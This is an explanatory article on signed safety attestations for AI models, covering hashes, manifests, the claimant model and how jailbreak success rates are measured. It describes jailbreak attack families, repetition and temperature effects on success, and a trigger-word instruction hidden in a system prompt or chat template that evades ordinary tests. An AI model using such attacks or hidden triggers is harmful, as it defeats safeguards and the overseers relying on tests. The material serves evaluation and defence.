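# Signed safety attestations for AI models: adversarial test results and refusal quality

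## What a signed safety attestation is and what a signature shows

A signed safety attestation is a document in which a named party states how an AI system behaved under adversarial testing and how well it chose what to refuse. Its digital signature reveals any later change to the text. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to get harmful output from the system, such as by rewording a dangerous request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. The parties who most want to know the result can seldom run such a test themselves. A hospital that buys a chatbot, a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model and a regulator all have to rely on another party's account. Security engineers call anyone who uses an attestation to make a decision a relying party.

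Signed safety attestations borrow their form from software security, where publishers sign programs so that users can detect tampering. Because the cryptography is very strong, readers may mistakenly assume the test result is equally reliable.

The developer of a hypothetical chat model, Model M, might publish and then sign this statement: "Testers were allowed ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and got harmful output from Model M on 12 of them. Model M refused 45 of 500 acceptable requests."

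### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-224, a common hash function, turns a text of practically any length into 224 bits. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins 730e109b in hexadecimal. Adding a full stop at the end gives a hash that begins 619cba8e and differs in 111 of the 224 bits, about as many as if the new hash had been picked at random.

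The US federal *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) lists two properties that a hash function should have. It should be infeasible to construct an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. The second property protects a relying party against the signer. If Model M's developer could write a frank report and a flattering one with the same hash, a signature on either would be valid for both.

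A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. In most NIST-approved schemes, Model M's developer would hash its sentence and feed the hash and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns the signature, a string of bits. The hospital receives the sentence and the signature and computes its own hash of the sentence. It then runs a verification algorithm on that hash, the signature and the developer's public key to check whether the signature is valid.

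If a reseller changes "12 of 200" to "2 of 200" before passing the document on, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. But the check passes if the developer counted 12 successes and wrote "2 of 200" before signing. It also passes if the developer was honest but used a poor grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful) that missed ten of the twelve. NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures* lists assurances that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information did not change afterwards, but not that the information is true.

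A signature identifies the signer only if somebody has established who owns the public key used to check it. NIST notes in its standard that anyone with a matching key pair could sign a message and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which an organisation that both sides trust signs a statement of who owns the public key. The owner must also keep the private key secret, because anyone who steals it can produce signatures that pass every check.

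A successful signature check shows that someone who controlled the developer's key approved this exact text. The developer therefore cannot easily deny the statement later, which cryptographers call non-repudiation. If the hospital discovers the ten missing successes, it can show a court or a newspaper who wrote "2 of 200".

### The claimant model and its three kinds of claim

In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, approved the paper *Signing ML Artifacts*. The paper recommends the claimant model, in which the producer of an AI model makes claims about it in signed attestations. The consumer decides whether to trust the producer's identity, then checks the signature, and may believe the claims if the signature is valid. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer trusts that producer less from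 then on.

CoSAI sorts the claims into three categories, all ending in "as attested by identity A".

| Category | Form of the claim | Example for Model M | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash | The hash of the file holding M's weights | Recompute the hash from the file |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I | M is a named base model, further trained on a named dataset | Inspect training records or repeat the training |
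| Generic property | Model X has property P | Testers succeeded on 12 of 200 harmful requests | Repeat the test, or trust whoever ran it |

A safety score belongs in the last row, since CoSAI's example of a generic property is a benchmark score. The difference in the right-hand column is important because anyone who holds the weights can expose a false integrity claim in minutes, but can't tell from the file how often testers broke the model. CoSAI's penalty for false claims is lost trust, which works only when somebody discovers the false claim, and a false safety score is hard to detect. One harmful answer from Model M wouldn't refute its attestation, which already lists twelve.

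Trillian is Google's open-source software for tamper-evident logs. Its documentation includes *Claimant Model In-Depth*, which describes a claimant, a believer who acts on the claim, and a verifier who can test it, since the believer generally cannot. Under this model, every claim must be falsifiable. "Fewer than 20 of these 200 requests succeeded within ten attempts" meets that requirement, but "Model M is robust" does not, because no observation would settle it.

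One signed statement can also contain several claims that need different verifiers. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* describes a hypothetical phone maker that signs a software update's hash and version number, thereby claiming that the hash is genuine, that the version number is unique, and that the update works and has no known weaknesses. The maker's security team can check the hash and the version number, but an outside security company checks the last claim. The claims in Model M's sentence also need different verifiers. Checking that the tested model was the one on sale requires access to both, checking the count of 12 requires the transcripts, and judging whether the 200 requests were a fair sample of what attackers want requires knowledge of the attackers.

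CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers must also test rigorously. Its remit excludes content safety, including hateful content and the generation of malware or phishing. It therefore offers a sound way to package a safety score, but no guidance on how to produce one. Adoption is furthest along for the simplest claims. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which lets customers verify that the files are NVIDIA's and intact.

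### Attestation, audit, certificate and system card

In software security, an attestation is a signed statement by a named party that a named system has a stated property. In product certification, the word has a stricter meaning. Under the international definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, someone first decides that the evidence shows a product meets its requirements, and then issues a statement saying so. Model M's sentence does not meet this definition, because it reports 12 successes but no requirement to compare them with. It could have qualified if the developer had first set a limit of, say, 20 and then decided that the model met it. Gaia-X's entry also notes that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

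ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard that defines these terms, describes an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. An audit may lead to an attestation, but a party can also issue an attestation without an audit.

Certification is attestation by a third party, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) puts it, and a certificate is the document that results. When the supplier attests to its own product the proper word is declaration, and Electropedia's *first-party attestation* advises against "self-certification" because readers may take it for the work of a certification body. Hiring a consultant does not change the category: under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outsider whom the supplier controls is still first-party. (The certificate that ties a key to its owner is a different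 thing with the same name. A valid one does nothing to certify the model.)

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It usually makes dozens of claims and has to compress them. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the persuasion section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's voice mode low risk and found that its text mode "marginally" crossed into medium, and the headline score was "Medium". Samadi observes that such a label may spread more easily than its qualifications. If a developer signed a system card, the signature would preserve both the label and the qualifications, but it would not make the label any better supported.

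### Who could gain by misstating

A safety attestation involves four roles. The developer builds the system, the evaluator tests it, the signer signs the statement with a name and key, and the relying party acts on the statement. One organisation may hold several roles. Model M's developer, for example, is also its evaluator and signer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assigns "very little confidence" to results that a developer reports without verification.

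The developer has the most obvious motive to make the results look good, because a low attack success rate helps sell the model and keep its release on schedule. It can get a low rate without lying, by giving the evaluator a version with stricter filters than customers receive, or by running the test five times and signing the best result.

Evaluators want the next contract and continued access to the model, so they have a reason to count failures leniently. An evaluator that also sells safety filters is tempted to count them harshly, because alarming results help it sell the filters. A signer who is paid per signature earns more by spending less time reading each attestation, and withdrawing a signature once it is public is embarrassing.

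A relying party, such as a company that builds Model M into a product that can access the web and customer files, can tell its customers that the attestation covers the whole product, even though the evaluator tested only the chat model alone. After an accident, the company can cite the same attestation as proof of due care. CoSAI assigns responsibility for the resulting system to the party that integrates the model, whatever the producer has signed.

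False attestations can also arise without the signer wanting them. Besides greed, Trillian lists software bugs, human error, coercion by a third party and stolen keys as causes.

### Why one number is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of goals, or of attempts, judged to have produced the harmful result. A goal is one harmful request that the tester tries to get the system to fulfil. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the system refuses.

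Model M's attack success rate is 6% (12 of 200 goals), and its over-refusal rate is 9% (45 of 500). An attestation needs both rates because a developer can improve either one by worsening the other. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Model M's developer could cut the 6% sharply by blocking every message that mentions a chemical, but then a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix would get a refusal. A relying party who saw only the attack success rate would think the model had improved.

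### An existing example

Akka, a software company, documents a red-teaming tool that produces a signed record of every run. The description is the vendor's account of its own product, a feature that customers must ask for and that the company warns may change without notice. According to Akka's *Signed evidence*, the signed statement records:

- the experiment's id and name
- the dataset's id and version
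- the build identifier and model name of the target
- the attack styles applied
- the id and version of the evaluator for every rule
- the version of the rubric for every "agentic" evaluator
- the hash of the final report

This list is useful because it fixes the versions of the dataset and the graders, which stops a developer from quietly swapping in an easier test later. But a reader who had only these fields could not work out Model M's 6%. They include no count of goals, no limit on attempts and no results, only the hash of a report that the reader would have to get separately. (Akka promises the outcome of every attempt in its introduction but leaves it out of the list of contents.) The fields also don't cover acceptable requests, so over-refusal is missing. The grader's version number doesn't show how often the grader is wrong, and a build identifier helps an outsider only if they can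 find out what was in the build and whether customers get the same one. The fields also include no date and no count of other runs that the developer chose not to show.

A valid signature on Akka's attestation shows that somebody with access to the signing key signed this record. The key is the one that the customer's build process uses for its own releases, and the same person could have signed a record of a run that never took place. Akka's description of the attestation as "proof the run happened" is therefore too strong. An auditor who receives Akka's bundle still relies on the developer's word, though the developer cannot later alter the record unnoticed. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to get stronger evidence by running the test inside trusted hardware that binds the model, the test and the result together.

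As of October 2026, these attestations appear to have no single accepted format, though several groups are doing related work. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signature format that NVIDIA uses, describes model signing as a first step and is working with CoSAI to add details such as training data sources and compliance attributes. Sharif has submitted an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it. The draft describes a scheme for signing the stages of a model's life, down to single outputs. Until a format is accepted, each signer decides what to include, and a relying party with two attestations has to check field by field whether they describe comparable tests.

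## Stating the claim and identifying the system tested

Two attestations are comparable only if both state which system the evaluator tested and what the test covered. "Model M is safe" states neither. It could mean that Model M never gives ordinary users harmful answers, or that a skilled attacker needs a week to get one. Because it is this ambiguous, it fails the claimant model's requirement that a claim be falsifiable.

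### Writing a claim that someone could refute

Model M's developer could write this instead:

> Between 1 and 12 September 2026, our own staff tested Model M, version 2026-08-20, with the components listed in the attached manifest. We tested it as a general-purpose assistant for adults. Testers had ten attempts at each of 200 requests for help with weapons, malware, fraud or self-harm. They wrote in English, used the ordinary chat window, and could not see the weights or change any settings. They got harmful output on 12 of the 200 requests. Model M refused 45 of 500 acceptable requests. We did not test other languages, images, versions that customers have trained further, or products that give Model M access to tools.

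Each limit in this claim gives a relying party information it would otherwise have to guess. The sentence about testers, for example, describes the attacker. Someone with a copy of the weights could run Model M without its filters or train it to stop refusing, and the 12 successes can't be used to estimate how often that person would succeed. The claim is therefore useful to a hospital whose patients will only see a chat window, but of little use to a company that plans to publish the weights.

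The list of harms matters because an average can hide a weakness in one category. If 50 of the 200 requests concerned malware and all 12 successes were among them, testers would have succeeded on 24% of the malware requests and on none of the others. The attestation offers no evidence about harms missing from the list, such as stalking, or about languages and uses that weren't tested. A filter trained mostly on English may miss a request in Spanish that it would catch in English, so a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would need a further test. It would also need one if it planned to let Model M advise on drug doses, because the developer tested the model as a general-purpose assistant.

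The dates limit the claim to attacks the testers knew of then. If somebody publishes a new way around Model M's safeguards in October, the September result is still true, but it is a worse guide to what attackers can now do. The claim is in the past tense for the same reason. Anyone with the transcripts can check that "testers got harmful output on 12 of 200 requests." That count supports the broader claim that "Model M resists 94% of attacks" only if the 200 requests resemble all other attacks, including those nobody has tried.

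The exclusions at the end help readers who would not work them out from the rest of the claim. Without them, a buyer who sees no mention of images may assume that the developer tested them. But a developer can also exclude so much that the claim is true but useless, such as a claim that the system passed a test of three requests in Latin. No rule of wording prevents this, so the relying party has to compare the scope of the claim with its own use of the system.

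### What Model M consists of

The claim refers to an attached manifest because "Model M" is the name of a product with many parts. The developer runs the product on its own servers, and customers send it messages over the internet. An input filter (a small separate model) scores each message for signs of a harmful request and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If the message passes, the server adds the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions from the developer that precedes every conversation. The server then arranges the text according to a chat template, which marks where the instructions end and the user's words begin.

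A tokenizer then splits the text into short pieces called tokens. The main model uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to compute how likely each possible next token is. The sampling settings control how the server picks one. The most important setting is the temperature. At zero, the server always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Once the reply is complete, an output filter scores it and replaces it with a refusal if the score is too high. Model M has no tools, such as a web browser, and no collection of documents to search.

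A change to any of these parts could change both of the rates in the attestation. The system manifest lists every part of the tested system with its hash or version, so that a later change to a listed part shows up. Here is Model M's, with invented hashes cut to six characters:

| Component | Entry in the manifest | Example of a change that could alter the results |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 3fa9c1 | Further training makes the model refuse less |
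| Tokenizer | Hash 88d20e | The model receives different tokens for the same words |
| Chat template | Hash 5b7714 | The template adds a hidden instruction to every message |
| System prompt | Hash e0c6a2 | Somebody deletes the instruction to decline weapons requests |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, replies of up to 1,024 tokens | A higher temperature makes rare harmful replies more common |
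| Tools | None | With a browser, the model reads web pages that attackers wrote |
| Retrieval data | None | A document in the collection contains instructions to the model |
| Input filter | Hash 19fe43, threshold 0.80 | A higher threshold lets more harmful requests through |
| Output filter | Hash c4420b, threshold 0.70 | A lower threshold blocks more acceptable replies |
| Runtime | Hash 7ad95f of the server software, type of processor | An update changes how the server rounds numbers |

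The manifest records "none" for tools and retrieval data because a missing row could mean either that Model M had none or that the developer forgot or chose not to list them. The manifest also includes hashes because a developer can attach the same version number to a different file, by mistake or on purpose.

Some components are harder to identify by hash than others. Many system prompts include the current date, so the hash of their full text changes every day. A developer with such a prompt could hash the fixed wording and list separately what the server fills in. Model M's prompt has no such variable text. A fixed collection of documents can have a hash or a snapshot number, but live web search can't, because the web keeps changing. An accurate manifest for a system with live search would list the search tool and its settings and note that the searchable content was not fixed.

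*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang et al., 2026) proposes a similar record for every published evaluation, with rows for model, prompt, tooling, retrieval, runtime and postprocessing. It adds a useful column for how the signer obtained each entry. The weakest source is the developer's own declaration. Stronger sources are a signed record from the software that built the component or a report from trusted hardware about what is running. So far, every entry in Model M's manifest is a declaration by its developer.

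### Hashing a model of many files

The first three rows of the manifest are less simple than they look because large models rarely come as a single file. Model M has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, about 16 gigabytes in total, and its developer stores them in four files. The tokenizer, the chat template and several configuration files are in the same folder.

If the developer signed each file separately, users could mix signed files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Somebody could combine the August weights with the March configuration, and every signature would be valid even though the developer had never released or tested that combination.

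OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the format NVIDIA uses for its catalogue, closes this gap by treating the files as one unit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of every file and its hash, with a single signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. The list can cover datasets as well as weights, configuration files and tokenizers.

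For Model M, the software would compute a hash for each file and write it next to the file's name. It would then put the list into a canonical form, a standard layout that ensures the same files always produce exactly the same text. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that the software can also compute a root hash, a short string that other documents can use to refer to the entire model. The developer would then sign the list. Later, anyone who has the files can recompute their hashes and compare them with the signed ones, and the check succeeds only if they all match. Red Hat tried this on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B. The check succeeded on the original files and failed after the tester deleted one configuration file.

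Hashing time is proportional to the model's size, so the software can also split large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. With the default piece size of one gigabyte, Model M's weights would need about 16 hashes. Hashing by piece is as secure as hashing by file, but the signer and the checker have to use the same method or their lists of hashes won't match.

A relying party should know two things about what such a list leaves out. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the open-source library that does this work, explains that the signer can tell the library to ignore chosen files. The option is meant for files that don't affect the model's behaviour, such as a readme, but the library has no way of knowing whether that is true. IBM's instructions for checking its signed Granite models leave out only the signature itself and files belonging to the version-control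 system, which is reasonable. (IBM also warns that model signing is still an experimental feature and may change.)

The other, larger omission is that the library hashes only the contents of the model's folder. Model M's system prompt, sampling settings, filters and server software are stored elsewhere, so a valid OMS signature would cover only the first three rows of the manifest. Model M's developer could replace those three rows with the folder's root hash, but would have to add the other seven itself. A developer that signed only the folder could switch off both filters without invalidating the signature.

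The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends a new signature whenever somebody derives a new model from an old one. This includes quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs faster. Companies often quantise a model after safety testing, just before they deploy it. The product name usually stays the same, but the weights have a different hash, and the attestation for the original does not cover them.

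### Naming a model whose weights are secret

The hospital can't recompute the hash of Model M's weights because it never receives them. It uses Model M through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to the developer's servers. A product name alone is a poor substitute for a hash. Su and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), who found that a commercial chat service changed substantially within months under the same name.

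A dated snapshot is the simplest improvement. The developer gives each release a dated name, such as "Model M, version 2026-08-20", and promises not to alter the model behind that name. Customers can then request that exact version, and an attestation can refer to it. But the hospital relies entirely on the developer's promise, which may cover only the weights and not the filters.

A commitment gives somewhat more. It works like a sealed envelope: the developer fixes its choice of weights now without revealing them, and can later prove what the choice was. Suppose that *h* is the root hash of Model M's files. The developer picks a long random number *r*, keeps it secret, and publishes

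*C* = Hash(*r*, *h*)

in the attestation. If a dispute arises, the developer gives *r* and the files to an auditor, who computes *h* and then *C* and compares the result with the published value. The developer can't substitute other weights, because it could not find a second input with the same hash.

Because the hash includes the random number *r*, anyone using it to test a guess about the hashed contents would have to guess *r* too. Even without *r*, nobody could reconstruct 16 gigabytes of weights from a short hash, but a competitor could hash the files of a free public model and find out whether Model M was an unaltered copy. The danger is greater for a secret system prompt, which may be only a page long. Anyone with a leaked copy could use a plain hash to confirm that it was genuine.

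A commitment fixes which weights the developer meant, but it does not prove that the evaluator tested those weights or that the hospital's requests reach them today. Those two facts have to be checked separately.

### Why test results cannot replace a manifest

All this bookkeeping would be unnecessary if changes to a system always showed up in its answers. The hospital could then repeat part of the test from time to time and look for a different result. Su and colleagues built DIB-Bench to find out how well this works. (The letters stand for deployment-integrity blindness, their term for a test that passes a system whose components have changed.)

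The researchers made six altered versions of an untampered system, changing one component in each: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval data, the software dependencies, or the step that edits the model's output. All seven systems did 120 tasks, such as answering factual questions, deciding whether a policy allowed a request, and refusing to reveal a secret. The researchers ran this nine times, once for each combination of three model pairs and three random seeds, which gave 7,560 scored examples. They then had increasingly strong graders accept or reject the answers: first fixed rules, then Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then GPT-5-nano, a commercial model from OpenAI. They also compared the hashes of each system's components with its manifest.

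| Method | Untampered system accepted | Tampered systems accepted (mean of six) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |
| Manifest comparison | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Mean acceptance of the tampered systems rose from 88.6% under the standard rules to 94.1% under GPT-5-nano. Su and colleagues explain that a better grader recognises more correct answers, and that most of the tampered systems still answered correctly. This seems right, but the result is weaker evidence about grader strength than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5-nano also accepted more answers from the untampered system than the standard rules did, so part of the rise is due to leniency. With only one model at each level, the difference between Qwen3-8B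 and GPT-5-nano may also have little to do with strength.

The graders judged whether answers were good, but the hospital needs to know whether the system follows its declared policy, and an altered system can still give good answers. Su and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-5-nano to flag answers that seemed to come from a system that departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the answers from the untampered system and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt, so its flags were useless for detecting the change.

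The tests caught tampering when they happened to probe the behaviour that had changed. For example, the system with altered text editing failed every secret-keeping task under the standard rules. But a score can also improve after a substitution. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance rose from 92.8% to 100%, which would have looked like good news to a customer who watched only the score.

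There is also a mathematical limit on what any test of outputs can detect. Su and colleagues use ε to measure the difference between the original and altered systems. For a single request, the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of replies, and ε is the average of this gap over the requests that the test draws from. It is 0 if the systems behave identically on those requests and 1 if their replies never overlap. If a test sends *N* requests, its probability of raising an alarm for the altered system can exceed its probability of a false alarm by at most *N*ε.

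If ε is zero, the two chances are equal however many requests the tester sends. The grader receives the same answers with the same probabilities in both cases, so it cannot tell the systems apart. If a change to Model M altered one answer in a thousand, ε would be 0.001, and a test with 200 requests could do at most 20 percentage points better than guessing. If the tester knew which difference to look for, about 7.4 million requests would be enough, by the paper's formula, to detect such a change with less than a 5% chance of error, whereas comparing two hashes requires no requests.

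This limit matters in practice because changes that tests miss can be harmful. Su and colleagues showed this by adding an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a message contained a trigger word. Qwen2.5-7B made the same decisions as before on the 120 ordinary tasks, but on 58 tasks with the trigger word it produced harmful output 81% of the time. The figure was 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Comparing the manifests revealed the change at once because the hash of the system prompt was different.

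The researchers slightly overstate their result when they conclude that no amount of testing on ordinary tasks could have found this change. Identical decisions on 120 tasks don't show that ε is exactly zero, since the wording of the answers may have differed, and the other two models matched the originals on at least 96.6% of decisions, not all of them. The danger remains in practice, because Model M's 200 harmful and 500 acceptable requests would almost certainly not contain an attacker's secret word.

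DIB-Bench exposed two weaknesses in manifests. One is that a manifest can reveal changes only to the components it lists. The researchers omitted the sampling settings and the chat template from theirs. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed, and when they added an instruction to the chat template, 77.5% did, but both systems passed the manifest comparison. They then moved the trigger-word instruction into the chat template. This version behaved normally on the ordinary tasks, passed the manifest comparison, and gave harmful output on 86% of the tasks with the trigger word. For this reason, Model M's manifest includes both components, though its developer may have overlooked others.

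The opposite weakness is that harmless edits also raise an alarm. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning, or installing a minor software update, made the comparison fail although every decision stayed the same. Su and colleagues regard this as expected behaviour, since a hash can show only that something changed. Still, if Model M's developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt every week, the hospital will get an alarm every week and may start to ignore the alarms. Separate hashes for each component help a little, because the hospital can see that the prompt changed and the weights didn't, but somebody must then decide whether the change is small enough for the old test results to still apply.

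The percentages from DIB-Bench may not carry over to large commercial systems. The main tasks were synthetic, the tested models had between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters, and the researchers altered only one component at a time. Two public benchmarks, one for calling software functions and one for school mathematics, gave similar results. On a third, with only 16 banking tasks, switching to a much smaller model cut the success rate from 43.8% to 25%, so crude substitutions can visibly reduce performance. The study also left out attackers who forge the manifest itself. But the argument about identical outputs doesn't depend on model size or task type.

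## Designing the adversarial test and reporting attack success

A manifest identifies the tested system, but the attack success rate also depends on who attacked the system, by what means and how often. Later in September, Model M's developer retested the same version, with every hash in the manifest unchanged. The second test used 400 goals instead of 200, along with software that reworded each failed request and tried again. The testers succeeded on 60 goals (15%) within ten attempts, compared with 6% within ten attempts in the earlier test.

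### Goals

The developer first chooses the categories of harm and then writes goals for each. Model M's larger test has 100 goals each for weapons, malware, fraud and self-harm. A goal belongs on the list only if fulfilling it would do harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked a published list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many were innocuous, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were debatable and two were clearly acceptable. The team that compiled the list had reported success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, for the prompts with no attack applied. Rates like these may show only that the models answered harmless questions reasonably.

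Goals can also be too easy to refuse. If Model M's developer added 400 goals so blatant that no attack worked, the attack success rate within ten attempts would fall from 15% (60 of 400) to 7.5% (60 of 800) with no change to the model. A relying party needs to know how the developer chose the goals.

Differences in difficulty also make it risky to compare categories. If testers succeeded on 25 malware goals and five self-harm goals, the malware goals may have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing categories makes sense if both sets of goals are samples of what users ask, because the rates then describe the system in ordinary use.

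### Attackers and attacks

An attacker's access limits which attacks are possible. Model M's testers send messages through the API and see only the replies, like any customer. Someone with the weights could calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance of a refusal, and use a program to search for changes that lower it. Someone without the weights could run the same search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on Model M, which researchers call a transfer attack. Skill also matters, because a malware expert can break a project into parts that look harmless and can tell whether a plausible answer would actually work.

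*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attacks that illustrate the range. One translates the request into a language with little training data, one places it in a work of fiction, one argues for it persuasively, and one puts examples of a compliant assistant in front of it. Two reword the request after each failure, and two run a long automated search.

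No test covers every attack, so an attestation should list what was omitted. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) marks each relevant threat as covered, partial, unmeasured or out of scope. The software tests for leaks of private text from models split between a client's computer and a server, but Model M's developer could use the same labels, marking fiction as covered and translation as unmeasured.

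Politis and Pappas also accept a defence only if the same family of attack has worked on an undefended system. Without this control, a low success rate might mean only that the attack was weak. Model M's developer could first run its attacks on an older model with known weaknesses. If the attacks also fail on that model, their failure against Model M is little evidence that it resists attack.

A fixed attack sends the same prompts to every model. It is easy to repeat and lets testers compare two versions, but it finds only the weaknesses that whoever wrote the prompts had in mind. An adaptive attacker reads each refusal and changes approach, as a determined person would. The result depends on the attacker's skill, so it is harder for others to reproduce.

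Software can play either part. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) describes a test of this kind on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. An attacker model used four families of attack on 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than a team of people could type, and every apparent success got a second, independent judgement. Human testers cost far more per attempt, but they can follow up odd replies that the software wasn't programmed to handle.

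The developer must also decide whether to use public prompts. Public prompts let an outsider repeat the test, but the developer may have trained its model to refuse exactly those prompts. A sound test therefore includes some prompts that the developer has not seen. Model M's developer tests the model itself, so the most it can do alone is separate the staff who write the goals from the staff who train the model.

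Testing Model M with both filters on estimates the protection an attacker would face at the hospital's chat window, while testing it with the filters off shows how much protection remains if somebody bypasses them. Model M's manifest lists both filters and their thresholds, so the 15% result applies with the filters on. It would be wrong to quote it for a customer whose contract lets them switch the filters off.

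The attempt budget needs a definition as well as a number. A conversation of ten messages could count as one attempt or as ten. The tester could stop at the first success or use the whole budget, and could use a second model to generate new wordings. For Model M, an attempt is one message in a new conversation, and the tester stops at the first success.

### What an attack success rate estimates

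Suppose one attack succeeds on 65% of goals and another on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients will do. In the same way, the 15% measured on Model M's 400 goals is useful to the hospital only as an estimate of how often such attacks would succeed on goals like these.

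To pin down "such attacks" and "goals like these", the researchers specify three things:

- the success criteria, which settle what replies count as harmful
- the distribution of goals, which is the population that the test goals are meant to represent
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources

Together they define a probability, which the test estimates. For one attempt at each goal it is

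*α*₁ = P(the reply to a randomly drawn goal meets the success criteria),

and for a budget of *K* attempts it is

*α*ₖ = P(at least one of *K* replies to a randomly drawn goal meets the success criteria).

Model M's testers succeeded on 12 of the 400 goals (3%) on the first attempt. (The earlier test also had 12 successes, by coincidence.) The 3% estimates *α*₁, while the 15% estimates *α*₁₀. Comparing one model's *α*₁ with another's *α*₁₀ would be misleading, like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

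Two attack success rates can be compared if they estimate comparable probabilities, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own probability. A measurement is invalid if the test goals misrepresent the intended population or if the grader's verdicts depart from the success criteria. Adding more goals would not fix either fault, because it reduces only the variation due to chance.

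By this standard, Model M's 6% and 15% are not comparable, because the later test had new goals and a stronger attacker. A customer who saw only the two figures would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

The distribution of goals is the hardest part of this framework to apply. Model M's developer wrote the 400 goals itself, because nobody has a list of real attackers' goals to sample from. Strictly, the 15% figure applies only to the kind of goals this developer would write, and the developer should state this in the attestation.

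### What repetition does to the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in published research. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their attack sampled 392 replies to each prompt, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. The established attack got one reply per goal. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

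To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13B model, about 20% of individual replies succeeded under every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success among 49 replies rose with temperature.

Although the average stayed steady at higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker with 49 tries. The settings mattered mainly when prompts were repeated, although on the smaller 7B model the single-reply rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

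The researchers then tested whether an attacker could succeed just by repeating a prompt unchanged. They sent each of the 160 prompts from the flawed list to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. In the study that supplied the list, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the graders differed, and the innocuous prompts on the list raise all of these figures. The comparison still casts doubt on how much the elaborate attacks added.

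Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. When they sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, at least one attempt succeeded for 50% of the requests, according to a grader that scored how specific and convincing the replies were. A manual review they describe as informal put the figure at about 42%. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again.

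Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues' rewording attack succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while their fiction attack succeeded on 32% with only one. When both were allowed up to five replies, rewording fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. The researchers also cut the number of separate starting points for rewording from five to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

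All these experiments used small open models that are now several years old, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how current commercial systems would perform. Repeating a prompt can still raise the chance of at least one successful attack on any system whose replies vary, including Model M.

### From 3% to 15%

If every attempt at each of Model M's goals had the same independent 3% chance of success, all ten attempts at a goal would fail with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The testers would then have succeeded on the other 26% of goals, or about 105, but they succeeded on only 60.

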